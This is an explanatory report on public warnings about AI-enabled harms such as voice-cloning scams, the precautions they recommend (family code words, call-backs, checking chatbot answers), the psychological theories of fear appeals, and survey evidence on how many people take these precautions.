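# Public communication about AI risks and the uptake of recommended precautions

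## What are people told to do about AI risks, and what counts as doing it?

Governments, police forces, charities, banks and campaign groups tell the public how artificial intelligence (AI) might harm them and what they can do about it. They warn of everyday harms, such as fraud with copied voices, and of much larger ones, such as people losing control of highly capable AI systems. Most of their messages recommend a precaution, meaning an action that reduces the likelihood or severity of a harm. A private precaution protects the person who takes it, or their household. A collective precaution, such as writing to an elected representative in support of a safety rule, is meant to lower the risk for everyone. Uptake is the share of an audience that carries out a recommended precaution.

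### A call in a daughter's voice

Much of the private advice concerns voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice. On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. In *The Worst Day of My Life* (2026), her written testimony to the US Senate's aging committee, she recalled that a man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, put on a crying voice that she took for her daughter's, and demanded $20,000 in the name of a drug cartel. Arshad reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026) that she obeyed him for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. She rang her daughter only after her daughter failed to appear at the agreed grocery store. Her daughter had been at work the whole time. Del Mastro suspects that AI produced the voice, according to CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams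 are on the rise*, but nobody has confirmed it.

Carol Colacicco of Connecticut received a similar call but lost no money. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* reports that a man told her that her daughter was under arrest after a car crash, that the police had the daughter's phone, and that $25,000 would help. Colacicco called her daughter anyway, found her at work, and did not pay, whereas Del Mastro made the same check only after paying. The use of AI is unproven in Colacicco's case too.

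The standard advice for such a call is to hang up, ring the person back on a known number, and ask for a code word agreed in advance. The code word is harder to use than it sounds. Del Mastro heard the crying voice only briefly before the caller cut it off, and he kept ordering her not to speak. She would have had to demand the word from the caller and treat his failure to give it as proof that he was lying.

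### The private precautions

Calling back is the older piece of advice. The FTC (2023), the US consumer protection agency, told people not to trust the voice and to call the supposed caller on a number they knew to be right. Its fuller guidance, *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, adds that people should contact another relative or friend, even if the caller demands secrecy. Those who feel unable to hang up can ask a question that only the real person could answer, such as what kind of dog they have. That example is weak, since the same guidance warns that scammers collect personal details from social media, where people often post about their dogs.

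The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) recommends a code word, which the FTC's guidance does not mention, and keeping one's voice and image off the open internet where possible. A later FBI alert on fake kidnappings (2025) repeats the advice about a code word and tells families always to try to reach the loved one before they consider a ransom. In Britain, Age UK's *AI scams* recommends the same two precautions to older people and adds a telephone number, 159, that connects callers safely to their bank. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* gives the most detail. It advises people to choose something an outsider could not guess (so no birthdays or pet names), share it in person or over an encrypted channel, use a different one for each group, and practise.

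These bodies disagree about whether people should try to spot a fake. The FBI alert of 2024 advises them to look for distorted hands and odd shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. Age UK warns against relying on such signs, because the best fakes have none. It also withdraws an older tip, to ask a person on a video call to turn their head or wave, since fakes now pass that test. The National Cybersecurity Alliance still suggests switching to video, but advises people to ask for the safe word even then. Age UK's advice is better. Experts told CNN that most people can no longer reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Someone who listens closely to a good clone and hears nothing wrong may be falsely reassured, whereas a call-back works however good the fake is.

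| Private precaution | When people take it | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a code word or safe phrase | Once, in advance, with reminders | FBI, Age UK, National Cybersecurity Alliance |
| Hang up and ring back on a known number | During the call | FTC, Age UK, National Cybersecurity Alliance |
| Ask something only the real person knows | During the call | FTC, National Cybersecurity Alliance |
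| Contact another relative or friend | Before paying | FTC |
| Limit voice and pictures online | All the time | FBI |
| Look up an investment firm on the regulator's register | Before investing | Age UK |

Other private precautions concern people's own use of chatbots. The usual advice is to keep passwords, medical records and an employer's confidential documents out of the conversation, and to check any answer about health, law or money against an independent source. Parents are told to switch on the controls that some services offer for children's accounts. No alarming moment prompts people to take these precautions, and they have to repeat most of them every time they use a chatbot.

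### The collective precautions

A family code word does not reduce the supply of cloned voices. Arshad cites an assessment by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, of six voice-cloning products. Four let researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio, and required only that the user tick a box claiming the legal right to do so. The makers of the other two had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder. A law requiring such steps would protect even people who had never heard of voice cloning.

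Campaigners ask the public to help bring about rules of this kind, and also much broader ones on the development of the most capable systems. They mostly request political actions, such as writing to or ringing a representative, signing a petition, or supporting a safety rule when it comes up for debate. These actions are quick and easy to count, but people rarely learn whether they made any difference, whereas someone who rings a daughter back to check a suspicious call knows within a minute whether it was really her.

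### What counts as having done it

A family code word stops being a useful precaution if someone forgets it or leaks it. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies audio deepfakes and has a code word with his wife, advises couples to quiz each other now and then because they use the word so seldom, according to Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. When one of the magazine's editors proposed a secret question and answer to her family, a relative typed the answer into a group text, and they had to start again. A survey that asked only "Does your family have a code word?" would count a forgotten word, and perhaps a leaked one, as uptake.

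Call-backs are also hard to measure because only people who receive a suspicious call can make one. In a survey of the general public, most respondents can therefore report only what they would do, not what they did.

### How much harm there is on record

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893,346,472 (FBI, *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). These made up about 2% of the centre's complaints that year and 4% of all losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

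Investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a relative seems to be in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, and the FBI's wording leaves it unclear whether all of them involved AI. Even with every AI-related extortion complaint added, the total is below 1%. So the most widely repeated precaution, a family code word, guards against a small part of the recorded financial harm. It doesn't help an investor who watches a deepfake (AI-made audio, image or video of a real person saying or doing what they did not) of a trusted financial expert. That investor needs to check the regulator's register.

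The count is surely too low. Many victims never complain to anyone, and the FBI itself observes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. Arshad reports a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance which estimated that scams of all kinds cost 15 million American adults about $68 billion in 2025. AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams reported in the survey. Other surveys give figures that seem too high to be credible. NCOA's *What Are AI Scams?*, a guide for older Americans, quotes a global study of 7,000 people by the security company McAfee, in which 10% said they had received a message from a cloned voice and 77% of those said they had lost money as a result. Together, these figures imply that nearly 8% of all respondents had lost money to a cloned voice, whereas Gallup's 15 million victims of every kind of scam are under 6% of American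 adults. The two surveys cover different countries and periods, but respondents also cannot be sure whether the voice they heard was cloned.

### The features of a message

Researchers who test warnings change one feature at a time. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | One version | A contrasting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | The aspects of a subject that a message stresses, which suggest what the problem is and what to do about it | "Thieves are using cloned voices to rob families." | "Companies are selling voice cloning without checking consent." |
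| Locality | How close to the audience's own area a message places the danger | "A woman in your town lost $5,000 to a cloned voice." | "A woman overseas lost $5,000 to a cloned voice." |
| Explicit advice | A statement of exactly what to do, and where needed when and how | "At dinner tonight, agree a word that no outsider could guess." | "Stay alert to voice scams." |
| Personal relevance | How far a person sees a message as being about their own life | "Your grandson's videos are enough to copy his voice." | "Online videos are enough to copy a voice." |
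| Personal stake | What a person stands to gain or lose from the risk or the precaution | "If you pay, the money is gone." | "If you pay, your bank will refund you in full." |

Relevance, which is a perception, is easily confused with stake, which depends on a person's circumstances. A student who posts videos every day has a stake in voice cloning but sees little relevance if they think of it as a problem for pensioners. Stake can change without any new message. Age UK notes that since October 2024 British banks must consider refunding customers whom fraudsters tricked into making a transfer, whereas Del Mastro does not expect to get her money back.

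### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Studies also differ in which level of response they measure. The lowest level is awareness, which means that a person has heard voices can be cloned. The next is concern, which means that it worries them. Intention means that they tell an interviewer they will agree a code word, and self-reported action means that they say they have agreed one. Observed action requires someone to check, for example by asking two members of a household separately for the word and comparing the answers. When their story appeared, Colacicco and her daughter planned to use a safe word, which is an intention, and said they had switched on location sharing, which is a self-reported action. The intention–behaviour gap is the difference between what people intend to do and what they do.

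Losses along the way multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity wants to reach 1,000 people. If 60% of them hear its warning, that is 600. If half of those remember it, 300 are left. If 30% of the 300 agree a code word, 90 people have acted:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9%.

A study that interviewed only those who remembered the warning would report 30% uptake for the same campaign. The same proportional improvement at any step raises uptake by the same amount. Raising the share who hear the warning from 60% to 80% brings uptake to 12%, and so does raising the share who act from 30% to 40%. If a third of the 90 then forget their word, 60 remain.

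People do not always go through the steps from warning to action in order, and some have already taken a precaution before they hear any warning. One editor at Scientific American has had a family code word since elementary school, when her parents wanted to stop a stranger from collecting her. A survey would record that household as protected against voice cloning, even though the family did not adopt the code word because of a message about AI.

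### Measuring what a message adds

To separate a message's effect from what people would have done anyway, researchers compare people who received it with similar people who did not. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign respondents to different messages and compare their answers. For example, 1,000 people might read a warning with explicit advice while another 1,000 read the same warning without it. Because assignment is random, families that already had code words are split about equally between the groups, as is everything else that might matter. The weakness is that most of these studies end within minutes and measure only what people intend to do.

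A natural experiment uses differences in exposure that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, a hill might block a television station's warning about cloned voices from reaching half the villages in a valley. Researchers could then use police records to check whether the villages with reception lost less money to scams. This comparison would provide evidence about behaviour only if the villages were otherwise alike. They may not be, because a hill that blocks a signal may also keep out roads and jobs.

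Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardised effect size, called d:

d = (average in the message group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to agree on a code word. Those who read the explicit advice average 5.5, the others average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2.5. Then d = 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2, which is small by the usual convention (0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the explicit advice is more willing than about 58% of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

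Such a number is more reliable when the sample is larger. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a d of 0.2 runs from about 0.11 to 0.29. With 100 in each, it runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero effect. When the outcome is whether people took an action, researchers more often report percentage points. A rise in uptake from 9% to 12% is a gain of 3 percentage points but a relative increase of a third, and press releases usually give the relative figure.

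## How does a warning lead to action?

Most research on warnings draws on two psychological theories. The psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975 and later revised it, and the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992. Both wrote mainly about health, but other researchers have applied the theories to cybersecurity, online privacy and AI. In both theories, a person who hears a warning judges the danger and then the precaution, and what they do depends on how the two judgements combine.

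### Judging the danger and the precaution

Protection motivation theory breaks these judgements down into six beliefs. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (Du, 2026) used them to study how students treat AI's answers. Three of the beliefs concern the threat: how severe it is, how vulnerable the person is to it, and what they gain by carrying on unprotected. The other three concern the precaution: whether it works (response efficacy), whether the person could carry it out (self-efficacy), and how much time and trouble it would take. The thoughts in the table are invented.

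| Belief | A parent's thought about a family code word | Effect on motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "A fake kidnapping could cost us thousands." | Raises it |
| Vulnerability | "My daughter posts videos, so someone could copy her voice." | Raises it |
| Rewards of doing nothing | "It's nicer not to think about kidnappers." | Lowers it |
| Response efficacy | "A stranger couldn't give the word, so I'd know he was lying." | Raises it |
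| Self-efficacy | "I could ask for the word even with someone sobbing on the line." | Raises it |
| Response cost | "We'd have to agree a word, keep it secret and practise it." | Lowers it |

Together these beliefs produce protection motivation, which is an intention to protect oneself. Behaviour is supposed to follow from that intention.

A person can believe that a precaution works (response efficacy) but doubt that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Del Mastro might have been certain that a code word would expose an impostor but doubted that she could demand it from a man who kept ordering her not to speak. Advice to practise the word addresses that doubt, but an explanation of why code words work does not.

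### When people manage the fear instead

Rogers's theory explains why people take precautions better than it explains why a frightened person might do nothing. Witte's model addresses the second case. It builds on Howard Leventhal's 1970 parallel process model, in which a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. Witte combined this idea with beliefs about threat and efficacy. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes this as bringing fear back into the theory.

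People who hear a warning first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention before considering the precaution. If it seems serious and close, they become afraid and consider whether the precaution would work and whether they could manage it. If they believe both, they follow the advice to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, which they can do without becoming any safer.

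Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described such reactions in 1953. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they found that people stopped paying attention, turned against the communicator, or avoided the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat. After a warning about scam calls that use cloned voices, one listener might change the channel, another might call the charity alarmist, and a third might decide that only gullible people fall for them.

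Many warnings describe a danger but not the precaution against it. According to *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), listeners then rely on past experience and existing beliefs to judge whether they can protect themselves. Unlike most people, an editor at Scientific American who has had a family code word since elementary school would have relevant experience to draw on.

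A fake kidnapping call meets the model's conditions for action better than many public warnings do. The caller describes a severe and immediate danger, then gives exact instructions to stay on the line and wire the money, which seem effective and feasible. Del Mastro followed such instructions for five hours.

### One warning, two listeners

Witte and her colleagues also devised a score, the discriminating value, to predict which way a person will turn:

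discriminating value = standardised efficacy − standardised threat

Researchers ask people how far they agree with statements about the threat and the precaution, and add up the answers for each. They standardise each total by subtracting the sample's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A positive value predicts that the person will act on the danger, and a negative value predicts that they will manage their fear.

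Suppose that Ruth and Colin hear the same radio warning about cloned voices. In their (invented) sample, threat scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and efficacy scores average 18 with a standard deviation of 5. The warning alarms both of them equally, and each scores 26 on threat:

(26 − 20) ÷ 4 = +1.5

Ruth knows that she should hang up and ring back, and her family has a code word. She scores 28 on efficacy, which converts to (28 − 18) ÷ 5 = +2.0. Colin has no idea what he would do if he heard his son crying. He scores 13, which converts to (13 − 18) ÷ 5 = −1.0.

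Ruth: 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5

Colin: −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5

The model predicts that Ruth will follow the advice and that Colin will try not to think about the warning. A more frightening broadcast would lower his value further, but teaching him to ring back would raise it.

The score is meaningful only for people who already take the threat seriously, though. Petra, who thinks voice cloning is a problem for other people, scores 12 on threat (−2.0) and 13 on efficacy (−1.0). Her discriminating value is +1.0, higher than Ruth's, yet the model predicts that she will ignore the warning because it doesn't frighten her. The score is also relative to the sample. If a better broadcast raised everyone's efficacy by five points, the average would also rise by five, and Colin would still be at −2.5. To detect such an improvement, researchers have to standardise against scores from before the broadcast.

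### What frightening messages achieve on average

Four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, test different parts of the path from warning to action. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm people face if they ignore the advice. Bigsby and Albarracín examined what efficacy information adds to such messages. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, examined the effects of changes in people's beliefs about a risk, whatever had caused those changes. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, examined the last step, from intention to behaviour.

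| Meta-analysis | What changed | Evidence | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | How frightening the message was | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | How frightening the message was | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 on intentions and behaviour combined |
| Sheeran and colleagues | How people judged the risk | 217 tests for intention, 93 for behaviour | 0.31 on intention, 0.23 on behaviour |
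| Webb and Sheeran | How strongly people intended to act | 47 experimental tests | 0.36 on behaviour |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. It means the average person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, who saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The near-identical figure from Bigsby and Albarracín is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they started from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of studies and reused about half of it.

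Fear appeals worked better for actions that people take once (effect size 0.43) than for actions they must keep repeating (0.21). This suggests that a warning would more easily lead a family to agree on a code word than lead a student to check every answer from a chatbot. High fear had no clear benefit over moderate fear. In the 21 samples that allowed Tannenbaum and colleagues to compare the two, the difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is too wide to rule out either a useful gain or a useful loss.

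They also found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average. Fear appeals did backfire badly in single samples, such as the 52 smokers in an experiment by Leventhal and Watts (1966), where the effect was −1.57. An average can also hide people like Colin if the sample includes enough people like Ruth.

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and health organisations disagree about whether to use them. The best evidence against fear appeals comes from studies of behaviour. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues, summarised by Bigsby and Albarracín, measured only what people did and found an average effect of 0.11 across eight tests, which was not distinguishable from zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined behaviour with attitudes and intentions,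 and in about four-fifths of their samples, people answered on the day they saw the message.

These results also come from a narrow range of topics and people. The average age in Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples was 23, and about 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons concerned health. Both searches for studies ended before 2020, so the results offer little direct evidence about warnings of today's AI. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, messages about the environment and society, perhaps the nearest match to a campaign for AI safety rules, had an effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. But the 0.06 is based on 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics.

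### Does fear need efficacy?

Both theories predict that fear and efficacy each help, and also that they interact, meaning that the effect of fear depends on efficacy. Suppose that a more frightening warning raises willingness to agree on a code word from 4.0 to 4.2 among people who doubt the precaution, but from 5.0 to 6.0 among people who trust it. The interaction is the difference between the two increases, 1.0 minus 0.2, or 0.8. If fear added the same amount in both groups, there would be no interaction, even if people who trusted the precaution were more willing with either warning.

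Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 for fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those that did not. This fits a weak version of the prediction, in which such statements make fear appeals more effective. It counts against the strong version, in which frightening people without offering them a remedy backfires. But most of the comparison is between different experiments, so differences in topic, audience or recommended action could account for part of the gap.

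More direct tests of the interaction between threat and efficacy give weak support. Bigsby and Albarracín report that de Hoog and colleagues (2007) estimated the interaction at 0.09 to 0.14, depending on the kind of threat and the outcome, and that none of these estimates was statistically significant. Peters and colleagues found a clearer effect on behaviour (0.31) when efficacy was high, but from only six tests. Witte and Allen (2000) tested the interaction with a standard analysis of variance rather than the version designed for meta-analysis.

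Individual experiments disagree as well. Among those that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, Wong and Cappella (2009) tested antismoking messages and got almost exactly what the theories predict: fear had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81), with more than 270 people in each comparison. Wurtele and Maddux (1987) tried to persuade women to exercise and got something quite different:

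| Efficacy information in the exercise message | Effect of raising the threat (d) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.42 |
| Self-efficacy only | −0.11 |
| Response efficacy only | 0.75 |
| Both | 1.22 |

The threat worked best where the theories predict it should work worst. Each figure comes from only 40 women, so the margin of error is roughly 0.6 or 0.7 either way, and the order of the figures is weak evidence. Yet Bigsby and Albarracín, who searched for experiments that varied both fear and efficacy, found no other that changed the two kinds of efficacy information separately and measured intention or behaviour.

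Their larger analysis separates the two differently, by contrasting messages across all 158 comparisons. Fear appeals that explained why the precaution works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people they could carry out the precaution made no difference (0.29 with this assurance, 0.31 without). Including both kinds of information had no reliable extra effect. A warning about cloned voices would therefore do better to explain that an impostor cannot give the code word than to assure listeners that using one is easy.

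This seems to conflict with the largest effects that Sheeran and colleagues report. When an experiment raised people's sense of risk, their response efficacy and their self-efficacy together, the effect was 0.98 on intention and 0.45 on behaviour. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted different things. Bigsby and Albarracín classified the words in a message, whether or not anyone believed them. Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that measurably changed how people saw the risk, and these figures come only from experiments that also raised people's confidence. Telling Colin "It's easy, anyone can do it" may not make him any more confident, but rehearsing a call with his son might.

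The effect of 0.98 is based on only seven comparisons, by Bigsby and Albarracín's count. Sheeran and colleagues also left out experiments that failed to change how people saw the risk, so their results show what happens after a warning has persuaded people of the danger. A charity choosing a poster needs to know how often warnings persuade people in the first place.

### From intention to behaviour

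Intention is the last step before behaviour in Rogers's theory, and surveys show a fairly strong link between the two. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53, so differences in intention account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. A more recent review by Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, found a correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies. Part of that correlation reflects habit, because people who already do something usually intend to keep doing it. It fell to 0.22 once researchers took past behaviour into account.

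These correlations don't show what would happen if a message strengthened someone's intention. To find out, Webb and Sheeran collected experiments in which a randomly assigned group came to intend something more strongly than a comparison group did, and compared what the two groups later did. On average, intention rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

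The charity's test of explicit advice in the previous section produced an invented effect of 0.2 on willingness to agree a code word. If intention carried over into behaviour at the same rate as in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the effect on behaviour would be:

0.2 × (0.36 ÷ 0.66) ≈ 0.11

If 9% of people would have agreed a code word without the campaign, that would mean an uptake of roughly 11% with it. This is a rough guide, because the proportion may differ for smaller changes or other behaviours. For example, Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found a weaker link in experiments on physical activity.

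People fail to carry out sincere intentions for ordinary reasons. A father who decides at breakfast to propose a code word may forget by dinner, or his daughter may be away at university. Neither problem depends on how he judges the threat or the precaution, so a more persuasive warning might not help. An experiment on tetanus vaccination and research on emergency warnings suggest that specific instructions about when and how to act may help more.

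Few studies of warnings follow people far enough to measure this loss. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review, covered 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. The messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and the fear appeal made no difference there.

### Students who check AI's answers

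Du used Rogers's protection motivation theory to survey what makes students intend to verify AI-generated material before using it in their work, as a precaution against errors such as invented references. Du recruited students through Credamo, an online survey platform in China, and kept 432 valid responses from people who had used AI for learning. They rated 24 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with three statements for each of the theory's six beliefs, three for protection motivation and three for the intention to verify.

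All six beliefs predicted protection motivation in the expected direction. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations higher or lower motivation was when a belief was one standard deviation stronger and the other beliefs were the same.

| Belief about checking AI's answers | Link with protection motivation |
|---|---|
| Checking works (response efficacy) | +0.24 |
| I am able to check (self-efficacy) | +0.22 |
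| Mistakes would have serious consequences (severity) | +0.19 |
| I am likely to be affected (vulnerability) | +0.17 |
| Not checking saves me time and effort (rewards) | −0.21 |
| Checking takes too much time and effort (cost) | −0.18 |

Protection motivation in turn predicted the intention to verify, with a coefficient of 0.52. The indirect link from response efficacy to intention is therefore 0.24 × 0.52, or about 0.12. The coefficients for the efficacy beliefs are only 0.03 to 0.07 higher than those for severity and vulnerability. Each coefficient has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so the ranking could easily change in another sample. Du's main model adds the effects of the beliefs together, so it does not test whether threat matters more when efficacy is high.

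On average, students agreed most strongly that skipping the check was convenient (3.82) and least strongly that they intended to check (3.21). They were already fairly convinced that checking works (3.71). A university that wants more students to check might therefore achieve more by making the check quicker than by issuing another warning about invented references.

The coefficient of 0.52 overstates the link between protection motivation and intention, because people were partly answering the same question twice. One statement for protection motivation was "I am motivated to use AIGC cautiously in my learning activities", where AIGC means AI-generated content. One for intention was "I intend to verify the accuracy of AIGC before using it for learning tasks." Someone who agrees with one could hardly reject the other, and in Rogers's theory protection motivation is already an intention.

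Du measured everything at one time, so the survey can't show that the beliefs cause the intention. The influence may run the other way. A student who regularly checks AI's answers will catch errors, and will conclude that AI is unreliable, that checking works and that they are good at it. Something else may also produce both the beliefs and the intention. A tutor who marks down invented references and teaches students how to trace a source would raise perceived severity, self-efficacy and intention, and the survey would show the same correlations even if none of these affected the others. Some respondents may also tend to agree with sensible-sounding statements, or give the answers they think a responsible student should give.

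Du acknowledges the limits of a single self-report survey from one country and recommends experiments and measures of what students actually do. A university could, for example, give a randomly chosen half of a class a short lesson on tracing references, then give the whole class an assignment containing several invented references and count how many each group catches.

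## How many people take the recommended precautions?

Most figures on uptake come from surveys, and companies that sell fraud protection paid for many of those surveys. The surveys cover ordinary computer security much better than the newer precautions against AI. The longest series is *Oh, Behave!*, which the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, a security software company, have run every year since 2021. The latest edition, *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), covers 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore.

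### Knowing how and not doing it

One of the precautions in the series is multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026-2027* (Dobrontei, 2026) found that 21% of respondents know how to use MFA but either don't (14%) or have stopped (7%). Similar shares know how to create strong passwords (21%) or install updates (20%) but don't.

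People who have stopped using multi-factor authentication are a minority of those who go without it. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025) gives a full breakdown of how 7,000 adults in seven countries answered "Do you know how to use multi-factor authentication (MFA)?" in May 2025. The share who had stopped using it is 100% minus the combined share of the other four answers.

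| Answer | Share of all adults |
|---|---|
| Never heard of it | 23% |
| Heard of it, but don't know how to use it | 16% |
| Know how, but don't use it | 14% |
| Used it, but stopped | about 6% |
| Use it regularly | 41% |

About two-thirds of the 59% who did not use MFA had never heard of it or did not know how it worked. Ignorance was therefore a more common obstacle than the gap between knowing and doing, which CybSafe emphasized in its headline.

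CybSafe also asked people who knew how to use MFA but didn't use it why not. The most common reason was that they thought passwords alone were strong enough (37%), followed by the belief that MFA adds no protection (18%). Another 17% did not always have their phone with them. The first two reasons are doubts about whether MFA is worth having, which fall under response efficacy in Rogers's theory.

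Older people did better than younger ones, but the gap is smaller than the one in CybSafe's executive summary, which compares the 49% of Baby Boomers who use MFA regularly with "just 17% of Gen Z". In the full report, 17% is the share of Gen Z who know how to use MFA but don't, so the summary seems to report non-users as users.

### Are people taking fewer precautions than before?

*Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (Dobrontei, 2026) describes a "behavioral backslide". Awareness of multi-factor authentication (MFA) rose from 52% in 2021 to 77% in 2025, but regular use fell from 94% in 2022 to 53% in 2025. The share of people who always install updates immediately also fell, from 44% to 31%.

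The fall in MFA use is much smaller than it looks, and may not have happened. In 2025, 41% of all respondents used MFA regularly and 77% had heard of it:

41 ÷ 77 ≈ 0.53

The 53% appears to be a share of the people who had heard of MFA, not of everyone. The 94% can hardly be a share of everyone either, since only 52% had heard of MFA a year earlier. If it is also a share of those who had heard of MFA, and awareness was still about 52%, then about 49% of all respondents (0.94 × 0.52) used MFA regularly in 2022, and the fall would be from 49% to 41%. If the 94% covered only people who had already switched MFA on, use among the whole public may even have risen. The 94% is probably also high because enthusiasts tend to hear of a new precaution first. As other people learn of it, the share of users among those who know about it falls, even if nobody gives it up.

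Evidence from outside the series does not show a collapse. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), from Okta, a company that manages logins for employers, draws on records of behavior rather than self-reports. It found that use of multi-factor authentication (MFA) among staff at Okta's customers was still rising in January 2025. Employers can make MFA compulsory, so this is weak evidence about people's private accounts. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Cyber Readiness Report 2024* (2024) found no significant change in American consumers' security habits between 2023 and 2024.

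### Overload and fatalism

In the same series, the share of people who limit what they do online because security information overwhelms them rose from 34% to 43% in three years. The share who see no point in protecting themselves because their information is already out there rose from 22% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. If these trends are real, more people now have less reason to follow advice about AI risks.

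But the countries in the survey changed. The 2025 edition included Brazil and Mexico for the first time. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Less Than Half of AI Users Trained on Security and Privacy Risks* (2024) lists New Zealand's cyber security centre as a partner for the 2024 edition, but the 2025 sample included nobody from New Zealand. The share of respondents who reported feeling overwhelmed rose from 37% to 43% between those two editions, which accounts for 6 points of the 9-point increase.

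A rough calculation shows how much the newcomers could explain. Suppose that each of the seven countries supplied the same number of people, and that the five others stayed at the 2024 average of 37%. To bring the overall figure to 43%, Brazil and Mexico would have had to average:

(7 × 43 − 5 × 37) ÷ 2 = 58%

That is high, given that the highest figure for any country on a related question, whether people find online security confusing, was India's 56%. For fatalism, which rose from 30% to 34% that year, the same calculation gives 44%, which is quite plausible. However, fatalism had already risen by 8 points before Brazil and Mexico joined. The change of countries probably explains part, but not all, of each trend.

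People in some countries also seem more likely to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Respondents in India and Mexico were the most confident that they could stay secure online, but also the most confused and intimidated by security information. Across the 2025 sample, more people than in 2024 found security easy, and more also found it confusing. Adding a country where people agree readily would produce both increases even if nobody's views had changed.

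CybSafe also changed some of the wording. Until 2024 it asked whether staying secure was "not possible" or "not worth the effort", and in 2025 it dropped the "not" from both. The share who thought security possible rose by 21 points, and the share who thought it worth the effort rose by 17. CybSafe considers these increases too large for the wording alone to explain, but a tendency to agree with survey statements would raise both figures. The statements about overwhelm and fatalism were separate, so this change does not explain the rise in either.

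### Confidential data in chatbots

CybSafe's 2025 survey also measured a precaution specific to AI, keeping an employer's confidential information out of chatbots. CybSafe asked the 2,521 respondents who used AI at work, "Have you ever shared sensitive work information with AI tools without your employer's knowledge?" and 43% said yes. That is about 1,080 people, or roughly 24% of the 4,555 employed people in the survey and 15% of all 7,000 respondents. The executive summary describes the 43% less precisely as a share of "workers", and a campaign page from the National Cybersecurity Alliance as a share of "users".

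Half of those who had shared something had shared internal company documents, and 44% had shared data about customers or clients. Those who had "ever" shared something include both people who did it once and people who do it daily. The remaining 57% said they never had.

In the 2026–27 edition, the figure is 32% of people who use AI at work. This edition covers five countries instead of seven, having added Singapore and dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico. India had the highest rate in 2025 (55%), and its greater weight would tend to push the average up. That makes a real improvement more likely, though the other country changes could also have affected the average. In addition, 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share, so they partly have to guess how to follow the precaution.

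### Family code words

No independent survey of a random sample seems to have measured how many households have a code word. The best available figure comes from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), which reports on a September 2025 survey of 1,988 Australians. Of these, 74% agreed that they should set up a safe word with their loved ones, and 20% said they had.

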